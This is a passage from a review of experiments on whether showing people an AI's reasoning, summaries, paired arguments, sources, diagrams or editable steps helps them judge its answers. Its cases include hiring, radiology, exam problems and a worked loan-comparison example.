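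A physician who has examined a patient may know something that the program does not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, recreated this situation with 752 people acting as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula with weights of 1 for education, 1.2 for experience and 1.5 for fit determined whether hiring the candidate was the right decision. One extra point for fit multiplied the odds in favour of hiring by about 4.5, compared with 2.7 for education.

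The AI never saw the rating for fit. Participants did not see it in the first 20 rounds either, but they saw it in the next 20, and the researchers told them that the AI could not. In every round, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct one.

One group saw only a notice that the AI was thinking. A second group saw reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers had edited into three lines of argument that all ended in the same recommendation. A third group saw only the first of these arguments. Because of the editing, both texts were closer to summaries of transcripts than to raw transcripts.

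| Measure | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, fit unknown | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, fit known to the user | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from knowing fit | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Participants agreed with the AI less and became more accurate once they had information the AI lacked, whether or not they saw its reasoning. But those who saw reasoning changed their behaviour less and gained less from the extra information, even though they had committed to their own decision first and knew exactly what the AI was missing. The effect per person was small. A rise in agreement from 77.3 to 81.7 percent is slightly less than one decision per person over 20 rounds.

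When neither side knew the rating for fit, showing the reasoning produced a modest benefit. Chen and colleagues had set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in these rounds and less accurate once people knew the rating. The same tendency to agree could therefore help in one half and hurt in the other. Suppose the text makes people switch to the AI's view in an extra share *s* of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. If the AI is right in a share *a* of those cases and the person in a share *h*, the person's accuracy in them changes by

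s(a − h)

When s = 0.18, the person gains 3.6 correct decisions per 100 disagreements if the AI is right in 60 and the person in 40, and loses 3.6 if the person is right in 60 and the AI in 40.

The agreement rates are consistent with this account. Without reasoning, people disagreed with the AI in 11.3 percent of final decisions when they did not know the fit and in 22.7 percent when they did. Extensive reasoning reduced this disagreement by 2.0 and 4.4 percentage points respectively, or 18 and 19 percent. Brief reasoning reduced it by 12 and 18 percent. In both cases, people were no less likely to give in to the AI when they had the better information.

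The smaller accuracy gain slightly overstates the damage. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two halves of the experiment, and the extensive reasoning had already raised accuracy in the first half, leaving less room for improvement. If the reasoning only moved people towards the AI, it raised first-half accuracy by at most 2.0 points, the same amount that agreement rose. This increase would explain at most 2.0 of the 3.2 points by which the gain shrank, so at least 1.2 points would be a real loss in the second half.

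The task was artificial, and participants had only three numbers and ten past decisions to go on. An experienced recruiter might defend a judgement more firmly. Still, when people knew the rating for fit, the brief text raised agreement almost as much as the extensive one, which is hard to explain by overload.

### Flaws that readers notice and a sentence that sways them

Text that persuades people can also put them off if they notice a flaw in it. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, along with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted flaw. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither, and it appeared at once, after a delay, or when the person clicked a button.

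People accepted 94 percent of answers with sound reasoning and 86 percent of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96 percent when the text expressed certainty, 84 percent when it expressed doubt, and 91 percent when it expressed neither. Timing made no significant difference, but with about 23 people for each timing, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Readers evidently noticed some of the flaws. But in the published example, the flawed text places Miami in California and then correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. A reader who rejected the answer because of that mistake would have rejected a correct one. The lower acceptance rate shows that readers reacted to bad reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning helped them find wrong answers.

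The sentence about certainty had at least as large an effect on people's actions as the soundness of the reasoning did. Such a sentence could be useful if the model expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong, but in this experiment the researchers had added it without regard to whether the reasoning was sound, so it carried no information.

Many participants said they used the reasoning to check the answer, and some wanted separate steps so they could see where it went wrong. These self-reports call for caution because, in the LSAT experiment, people who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while using AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more than others did.

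In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people find different kinds of flaw in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a moral situation, an AI's verdict, and a step-by-step explanation. Some explanations left out an important step, some contradicted themselves, and some included an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and then rated their trust in the system. In the table, d′ is the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, calculated here from the published rates.

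| Explanation | Said it contained an error | d′ | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Left out a step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Invented a detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

People were much worse at noticing a missing step than a false or contradictory one, probably because nothing in the text draws attention to an omission. This is a problem for transcripts, whose best-documented fault is omitting something that influenced the answer. Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined explanations from six models without planting errors in them. Readers who saw no error in a flawed explanation gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations.

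Trust also correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict, at 0.82. Readers may have judged the reasoning by whether they liked its conclusion, though convincing reasoning may also have led some to accept the verdict. Moral questions are a hard test here because they have no agreed answer to check the conclusion against.

Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error. They reported an error in 50 percent of cautiously worded explanations, 47 percent of neutral ones and 41 percent of confident ones. These figures seem to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because they are well below the 58 percent average for flawed ones alone. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

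In *Watching AI Think* (2026), chatbot users who could see the model's thinking often took the time it spent as a sign of effort. Those whose chatbot offered expert advice said that seeing the thinking made them more trusting and more willing to accept its suggestions. A long wait may well mean more computation, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Radiologists who did better

The best evidence of a benefit comes from professionals. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

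Some participants worked without AI. The rest saw output from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, much shorter than many reasoning transcripts.

Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than those with the list, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. These are large effects, and the participants were people who might use such a system.

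Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong, and the comparison with the list supports this. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63 to 80 percent of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. With the step-by-step explanation, they followed a wrong diagnosis 30 percent of the time.

But radiologists who saw little more than a diagnosis resisted wrong advice just as well, following it 25 to 31 percent of the time. The main difference was that those who saw the steps followed correct advice more often when its explanation contained errors (94 against 81 percent). The list may have been unusually harmful, perhaps because naming five possibilities made it seem complete.

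Asking GPT-4 for steps also raised the accuracy of its own diagnoses from 75 to 80 percent, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the advantage remained, with the odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.7 times as high with the steps as with the plain diagnosis. When they kept only the cases where all three forms were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94 percent with the steps and 90 percent with the plain diagnosis, and the difference was no longer significant. This second check is stricter, but it discards some of the cases in which an explanation could have mattered most.

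With only 23 or 24 radiologists in each of these groups, the advantage over the plain diagnosis is uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that reasoning text is useless to experts. A radiologist can check a sentence about a scan against the scan itself, while someone struggling with an LSAT problem has nothing independent to check against. Short texts also help. The students Lim and colleagues tested found nearly all the planted errors in plain steps when they had only about four steps to read. Schröppel also cites a 2025 study by Schelhorn and colleagues as evidence that showing reasoning can improve how people work with AI.

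Physicians like to see where a claim comes from. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge 315 cases answered by OpenAI's o3 model, with and without tools such as literature search. The physicians preferred the reasoning with visible tool use in 84 percent of cases. In one case, the patient had a racing heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended the usual drug, adenosine. With tools, it found a guideline warning against adenosine for such patients and recommended verapamil instead.

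A citation to a guideline gives a physician something to check, which is what Clancey wanted from a justification. But Yan and colleagues measured preference, and the physicians may have preferred the reasoning because searching had improved it, not because they could see the search. The physicians also ranked some wrong answers first. Yan and colleagues count this as overreliance, which may be too harsh, because the physicians had to rank one of the three answers in each case first even if all were wrong.

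Visible support can make an AI answer more persuasive, even when the answer is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect for cited sources. Physicians whose own answer was right resisted a wrong AI answer 92 percent of the time when they thought no citation supported it, but only 35 percent of the time when they thought one did.

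*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that a diagnostic model's confidence rose over a conversation but did not predict whether its diagnosis was right. The paper infers that merely giving physicians the model's reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. This is a reasonable warning about reading confidence into a transcript, but a physician might still find a factual mistake in one. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence.

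### Overload or persuasion

The criticism that transcripts overload users is fair when applied to raw transcripts. People who have to study them find them tiring and hard to follow, and some ask for something shorter. The lower LSAT scores are also consistent with overload, though the different model and the button prevent a firm conclusion. None of these studies shows that reading effort by itself leads people to worse decisions.

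Persuasion is a larger problem than length for most users, because shortening the text does not remove it. In the LSAT experiment, the summary raised trust as much as the full transcript did. In the hiring task, one line of argument was enough to make people set aside some of what they knew. The leading assistants mostly offer summaries, so their users have much less to read but can still be swayed.

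Agreeing with a system more often makes sense when the system is usually right. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists could gain from following it more often as well as from understanding it. On the LSAT problems, people who saw only the assistant's answer already outscored it, so following it more closely would probably have lowered their scores. Half the assistant's answers to those problems were wrong, as were half the answers in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which also tried giving people arguments for and against an answer.

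Such a high error rate is useful for testing whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones, but few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time. Records of ordinary use are more realistic, but nobody has marked which answers were right. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations. When an answer contained a claim or recommendation that the user could check, and the user's next message responded to it, the user questioned the answer 29 percent of the time. Some users asked for support or confirmation, and others disputed the answer.

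In one collection, questioning leaned more towards disputes when the record included the model's reasoning text, with the ratio of requests to disputes 12 percent lower after adjustment for topic, model and other factors. In the other collection, that ratio was 16 percent higher. The collections differ in their users, models and recording methods, and a user who checked an answer elsewhere could look like one who accepted it without checking. The collections show that people question assistants in everyday use, but not whether the reasoning text helps them question the answers that need it.

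## The old remedies tried on language models, 2022 to 2026

Adding justification and dialogue to an expert system took a great deal of hand-written knowledge. A language model can justify an answer and reply to any question about it with almost no extra work. But it can write a justification for any answer it is given, whereas XPLAIN could cite only causal links that someone had entered. Several experiments since 2022 have tested whether these generated justifications and conversations help people judge answers, and whether a different layout or timing works better.

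### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared a justification with several alternatives. Its 125 participants, all high school graduates, judged answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The researchers wanted people who could follow an argument about such a problem but probably could not solve it. Each participant saw four problems that DeepSeek-R1 had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly, and lost 25 cents of their bonus for each answer they misjudged.

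One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw R1's transcript, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation, or paired arguments for and against the answer. A second DeepSeek model wrote the post-hoc explanations and the paired arguments. For the explanations, it was told to say why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

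| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Transcript | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Paired arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The paper concludes that only the paired arguments genuinely improved discrimination, because people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. The summary also met that standard, and the transcript barely met it. The transcript had a slightly higher d′ than the paired arguments, and people judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly with either, compared with 53.8 percent with the answer alone.

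People were more cautious with the paired arguments than with the transcript, rejecting about seven more of every 100 wrong answers and about seven more of every 100 right ones. That is worthwhile if half the answers are wrong and accepting a wrong one does serious harm. If an assistant were right nine times out of ten and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would make about 72 correct judgements per 100 with the transcript and 66 with the paired arguments.

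Even the advantage of paired arguments over the answer alone is uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce the seven-point difference between them, and the main text reports no significance tests. Paired arguments look promising, but the case for them is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies.

The ratings are a better reason to distrust one-sided justifications. In 83 percent of cases, participants said the post-hoc explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57 percent for the transcript. Yet the model that wrote the explanations had access only to the problem and R1's answer, not to R1's reasoning.

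People judged answers less accurately when they found the transcript helpful. They accepted 87 percent of those answers and judged 56 percent correctly, compared with 36 percent accepted and 67 percent judged correctly when they found the transcript unhelpful. A muddled transcript may sometimes have warned them that the answer was wrong. With summaries, accuracy was almost the same whether people found them helpful or not (57 against 58 percent), perhaps because summarising had removed the confusion.

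In the published example, R1 gives the correct answer to an integral. The argument for the answer works through the calculation. The argument against it lists mistakes that someone could make, such as a sign error in one step, but does not show that R1 made any of them. A careful reader might treat a list of hypothetical mistakes as mildly reassuring and a specific mistake as a warning, but the study did not test whether anyone did so.

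Earlier experiments had found no benefit from reading arguments for both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a round of counter-arguments. Humans wrote all the arguments, and each came with extracts from the text. The judges, the best 16 of an initial 32, had up to five minutes per judgement and could look at the text.

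Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with the extracts alone and 72.2 percent when they also had arguments and counter-arguments. When the rewards encouraged them to abstain unless they were at least 75 percent sure, the figures were 66.7 and 64.7 percent. None of these differences was significant.

Paired arguments may have looked better in 2026 for several reasons. Parrish and colleagues paid the writers of counter-arguments a bonus for winning, and a larger one for persuading a judge to choose the wrong answer, which gave them a strong incentive to make misleading arguments convincing. Their judges also had less room to improve, because the extracts had already raised accuracy, whereas people who saw only R1's answer did little better than chance.

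The tasks also differ. One reading question asked whether an alien ship in a story was taking its passengers to its masters or to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong option was that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. To refute it, a judge had to know that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is hard to establish in five minutes. A judge checking an integral has every step on the page. Parrish and colleagues thought debate might still help with highly technical questions. There may also be no real difference to explain, because the 2026 groups were so small.

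### Sources and contradictions

Unlike an argument, extracts from a text give a reader something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links to sources, a similar kind of support, separately from explanations. They asked 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant answered half the questions correctly. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

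| Response | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help. The explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as an informative explanation would. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit on wrong answers.

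Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent of the time for those who had links but didn't open any. The difference may be because more careful people opened more links. Even so, nearly two thirds of those who looked at a source kept the wrong answer. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users cannot always count on. Citations can even do harm. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians deferred more often to wrong answers that they thought a source supported.

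Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it was consistent. An explanation can therefore expose an error, but here only because it was badly made. The contradictions arose by chance in three of the 12 wrong explanations, so differences between the questions could account for some of the difference in acceptance.

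### What the user can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. This theory fits the results above fairly well. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, the user must trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall.

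This can make even a poor adviser useful. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the person working alone is right in a share *h*, and the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right. Together they are right in a share

a + (1 − a)h

If the AI is right 10 percent of the time and the person 80 percent, together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent. The second term comes from the cases in which the user rejects the AI's answer and has to start again, as Woods's engineer did with the unfinished circuit.

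Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments, including one of the debate experiments. They judge that in 24 of these, the explanation did not let people check the answer. In 21 of those 24, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three they did do better, but people did just as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. In all five cases where the explanation did allow checking, the pair outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking.

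The theory also implies that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A proof that the AI wrote after guessing the answer is unfaithful, but it still shows the answer is correct if every step is valid. A large model's full list of weights may be perfectly faithful, yet impossible to use for checking an answer. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people learn over time what an AI is good at. They also think that many decisions, such as predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, are hard to check whatever explanation the AI gives.

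The information a user needs to see depends on the question. In a variation on the maze, there are three exits and the AI names the one with the shortest path. Drawing the path to that exit is no longer enough, because the user can't tell whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. They did not test this, but the same reasoning applies to many everyday comparisons.

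Suppose someone asks an assistant which of two $6,000, 24-month loans is cheaper. Loan A costs $270 a month with no fee. Loan B costs $262 a month plus a $240 fee listed in the lender's documents. The assistant overlooks the fee and recommends loan B, but loan A is $48 cheaper, at $6,480 in total compared with $6,528.

| Form of explanation | What it contains | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
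| Transcript | 24 × 270 = 6,480 and 24 × 262 = 6,288, so B saves $192 | The arithmetic, which is correct |
| Justification | Over the same period, the loan with the lower total of payments and charges costs less | Whether the assistant's totals include charges |
| Paired arguments | For B: it costs $8 less each month. Against B: a fee above $192 would cancel the saving | Whether the documents mention such a fee |
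| Follow-up reply | After a question about fees: $6,480 for A and $6,528 for B | The new totals against the documents |

The transcript is the weakest of the four here. Nothing in it is false, but the error is an omission, so a user who checks every line will not find it. The justification is better because it includes charges, which the calculation left out. The argument against loan B, a rebuttal in Toulmin's terms, is better still because it shows the user what to look for and how large it would have to be.

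These versions show the four remedies in a favourable light. The assistant could just as easily justify its answer by saying that lower payments over the same period mean a lower total, which sounds equally sensible but hides the fee. The argument against loan B could be only a warning that the arithmetic might be wrong, like the one about the integral. An itemised list of every payment and charge for both loans, with links to the documents, would be more reliable than any of the four. It is the equivalent of drawing the paths to all the exits. None of this would show why the assistant overlooked the fee, but the user doesn't need to know that to choose a loan.

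### Asking follow-up questions

The follow-up reply in the loan example works only because the user thinks to ask about fees. Someone who asks a vaguer question, such as "Are you sure?", may get the same totals again.

Assistants are far better at conversation than any expert system was. Moore and Swartout's adviser could respond to "Huh?" by consulting its record of what its explanation was meant to convey. An assistant has no such record, but it can reread the conversation and try simpler words or an example. It is less able to explain why it gave an answer. When Hao and colleagues asked models to explain their answers, the models often left out the reason that had changed the answer.

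In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people conversing freely with ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, and saw examples such as asking for sources or why the answer might be wrong.

In 44 of 47 cases, the participant gave the same answer as before. In the other three, the participant's answer changed from wrong to right, but in two of these ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they were more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. The study is too small to rule out a benefit, and most answers were right to begin with, but more conversation did not guarantee better judgement.

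Most of the successes involved evidence from outside the model's own argument. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. In another case, about whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and then to 2006. The participant noticed the change, asked about individual facts in three more exchanges, and reached the right answer.

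Explanations may also discourage people from asking questions. In the larger experiment, participants could write a follow-up question they would like to ask. After a wrong answer on its own, 65 percent wrote one. Only 28 percent did after a wrong answer with an explanation, the same share as after a right answer with an explanation. When answers came with sources but no explanation, 47 percent wrote a question after wrong answers and 34 percent after right ones.

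Another option is for the AI to ask the user questions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people who made decisions with an AI's advice. When the AI asked reflective questions about its own suggestions, people became significantly better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Detailed reasoning had no such immediate effect, and visual explanations produced no significant change. This suggests that a question can be more useful than further argument. However, users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong, and *Engaging with AI* also warns that too many questions could lead people to overthink or reject good advice.

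### Editing the reasoning

Some designers let users change the reasoning instead of only asking about it. *Co-CoT* (2025) proposes that a model list its steps and let the user edit them before it gives a final answer. The user might ask it to change an assumption in the second step, and the model would rewrite that step and the steps after it. This comes closer to the shared control that Woods wanted, because the user can intervene before the model gives an answer to accept or reject. In the loan example, a user who saw a step that added up only the monthly payments could tell the assistant to include fees.

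*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that displays a model's chain of thought as a hierarchy of topics. Users can delete considerations they think irrelevant, add missing ones and clarify assumptions. Pang and colleagues report that 16 participants could quickly spot and interrupt faulty reasoning and steer the model towards answers that suited them. Hippo is meant for decisions with uncertain trade-offs, where the user's priorities matter as much as the facts. Steering is valuable for such decisions, but it can also produce an answer that merely reflects what the user already thought.

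Editing a model's reasoning can help a user who has already found an error in it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Deep Interaction* that a model told about a mistake in a follow-up message may admit it and then make a similar one. Their method lets the user correct the faulty passage directly, keeps the sound steps, and turns the edited reasoning into a new prompt. They report that this improved the rate of successful corrections by over 25 percent on science and mathematics problems. This rate measures whether the model recovers after someone corrects it, so it doesn't show how often users would notice the mistake.

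*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) measured what share of errors people found in step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. They found 73.5 percent with ordinary solutions, 80.6 percent with interactive text, 82.5 percent with an interactive display resembling a computer program, and 85.6 percent with an interactive graph. These gains are useful, provided that false alarms did not rise too.

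Few experiments on questioning or editing a language model's reasoning measure whether users make better decisions. Most report what people liked, how easily they could steer the model, or whether the model fixed its mistake. Research on expert systems also rarely measured whether users made better decisions.

### Diagrams in place of text

*ReTrace*, a tool that displays transcripts as diagrams, tests whether a clearer layout helps. It uses a second language model to sort a DeepSeek-R1 transcript into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it, and settling on an answer. Each phase gets a one-sentence summary, which users can open to see the original text. One version arranges the phases as nested boxes, and the other as a timeline.

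Eighteen people used both diagrams and the plain transcript, with a different problem for each format. Their descriptions of the model's strategy had a median quality score of 1.5 with either diagram and 1 with the plain text, on a scale from 0 to 2. They also reported less workload with the diagrams, and the reduction was significant with the boxes. One participant compared the plain transcript to a book without chapters. These results are some of the best evidence that better presentation can help people see the strategy in a transcript.

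Seeing the strategy did not help participants judge the answer. They were right about whether it was correct in 17 of 18 cases with the plain transcript, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy to reveal a difference. For example, most people can work out without a transcript how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May.

The diagrams did show participants how much of a transcript can be repetition. One problem was to find the number of years between the expiry of a truce in June 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422. Checking and refinement took up 88 percent of the steps in its transcript. A participant remarked that R1 had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. Someone who wanted only to verify the answer could have stopped reading there.

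In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave people problems hard enough to show an effect on decisions. Their system presents an argument as a map of short statements in boxes, with lines showing which statements support or oppose others. GPT-5.4 was given an answer, right or wrong, and wrote an argument for it, so the arguments were post-hoc explanations, not reasoning transcripts. Half the groups saw the map, and half saw the same content as organised text.

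The 204 participants each solved 15 problems of one type. Some had verbal logic puzzles, such as using a list of a person's other activities to work out when they could have gone to the park. The others had visual puzzles, such as completing a pattern of shapes. Five of the 15 explanations supported a wrong answer.

On the verbal puzzles, people with the map followed wrong explanations 14 percentage points less often and corrected them 13 points more often. All of the benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. On the visual puzzles, the map made people less accurate on both easy and hard puzzles. They rejected right answers 19 points more often and corrected wrong ones 23 points less often.

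Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the map fits the problem. A logic puzzle consists of statements, so a map can show which of them a conclusion depends on. A map of a visual puzzle turns shapes into words, which the user then has to match to the picture again. Many participants asked for marks on the picture itself. This agrees with Fok and Weld's theory that a display helps if it makes the answer easier to compare with the evidence. The result applies only to this kind of map, and a display that highlighted the relevant shapes might have done much better.

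Users' preferences were again a poor guide, because they favored the worse format for both types of puzzle. People solving verbal puzzles were less satisfied with the map than with the text and found it more demanding, although it helped them. People solving visual puzzles found the map more engaging and helpful, although it misled them, and they spent less time on each problem (28 seconds against 37).

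### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

People who accept explanations too readily might judge them better after forming their own view. Fok and Weld describe this as one aim of cognitive forcing, a family of methods that make people think about a problem before they rely on an AI. Users who see the explanation first can settle on the AI's answer. In the loan example, a borrower who had worked out each loan's total from the documents could compare both totals with the assistant's and would notice the missing $240 at once.

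Answering before seeing the explanation does not solve the problem on its own. Everyone in Wang and colleagues' experiment did this, yet the map still misled people on visual puzzles. The participants in Chen and colleagues' hiring task also decided first, and the AI's reasoning still led them to rely less on what they alone knew. Neither experiment included a group that skipped the first answer, so answering first may still have reduced the damage.

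In the exam study, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem had to give it before seeing R1's. They judged R1's answer correctly 80 percent of the time when they saw only the answer, but 64 percent of the time with the transcript and 62 percent with the paired arguments. Some of them may have abandoned a correct view after reading more. However, some of these percentages may be based on little more than ten judgements, so they are at most a reason to test experts and beginners separately.

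The method also takes time and effort, and people tend to like it less. Fok and Weld suggest combining such methods with explanations that are easy to check, so that thinking about the answer takes the user less effort.
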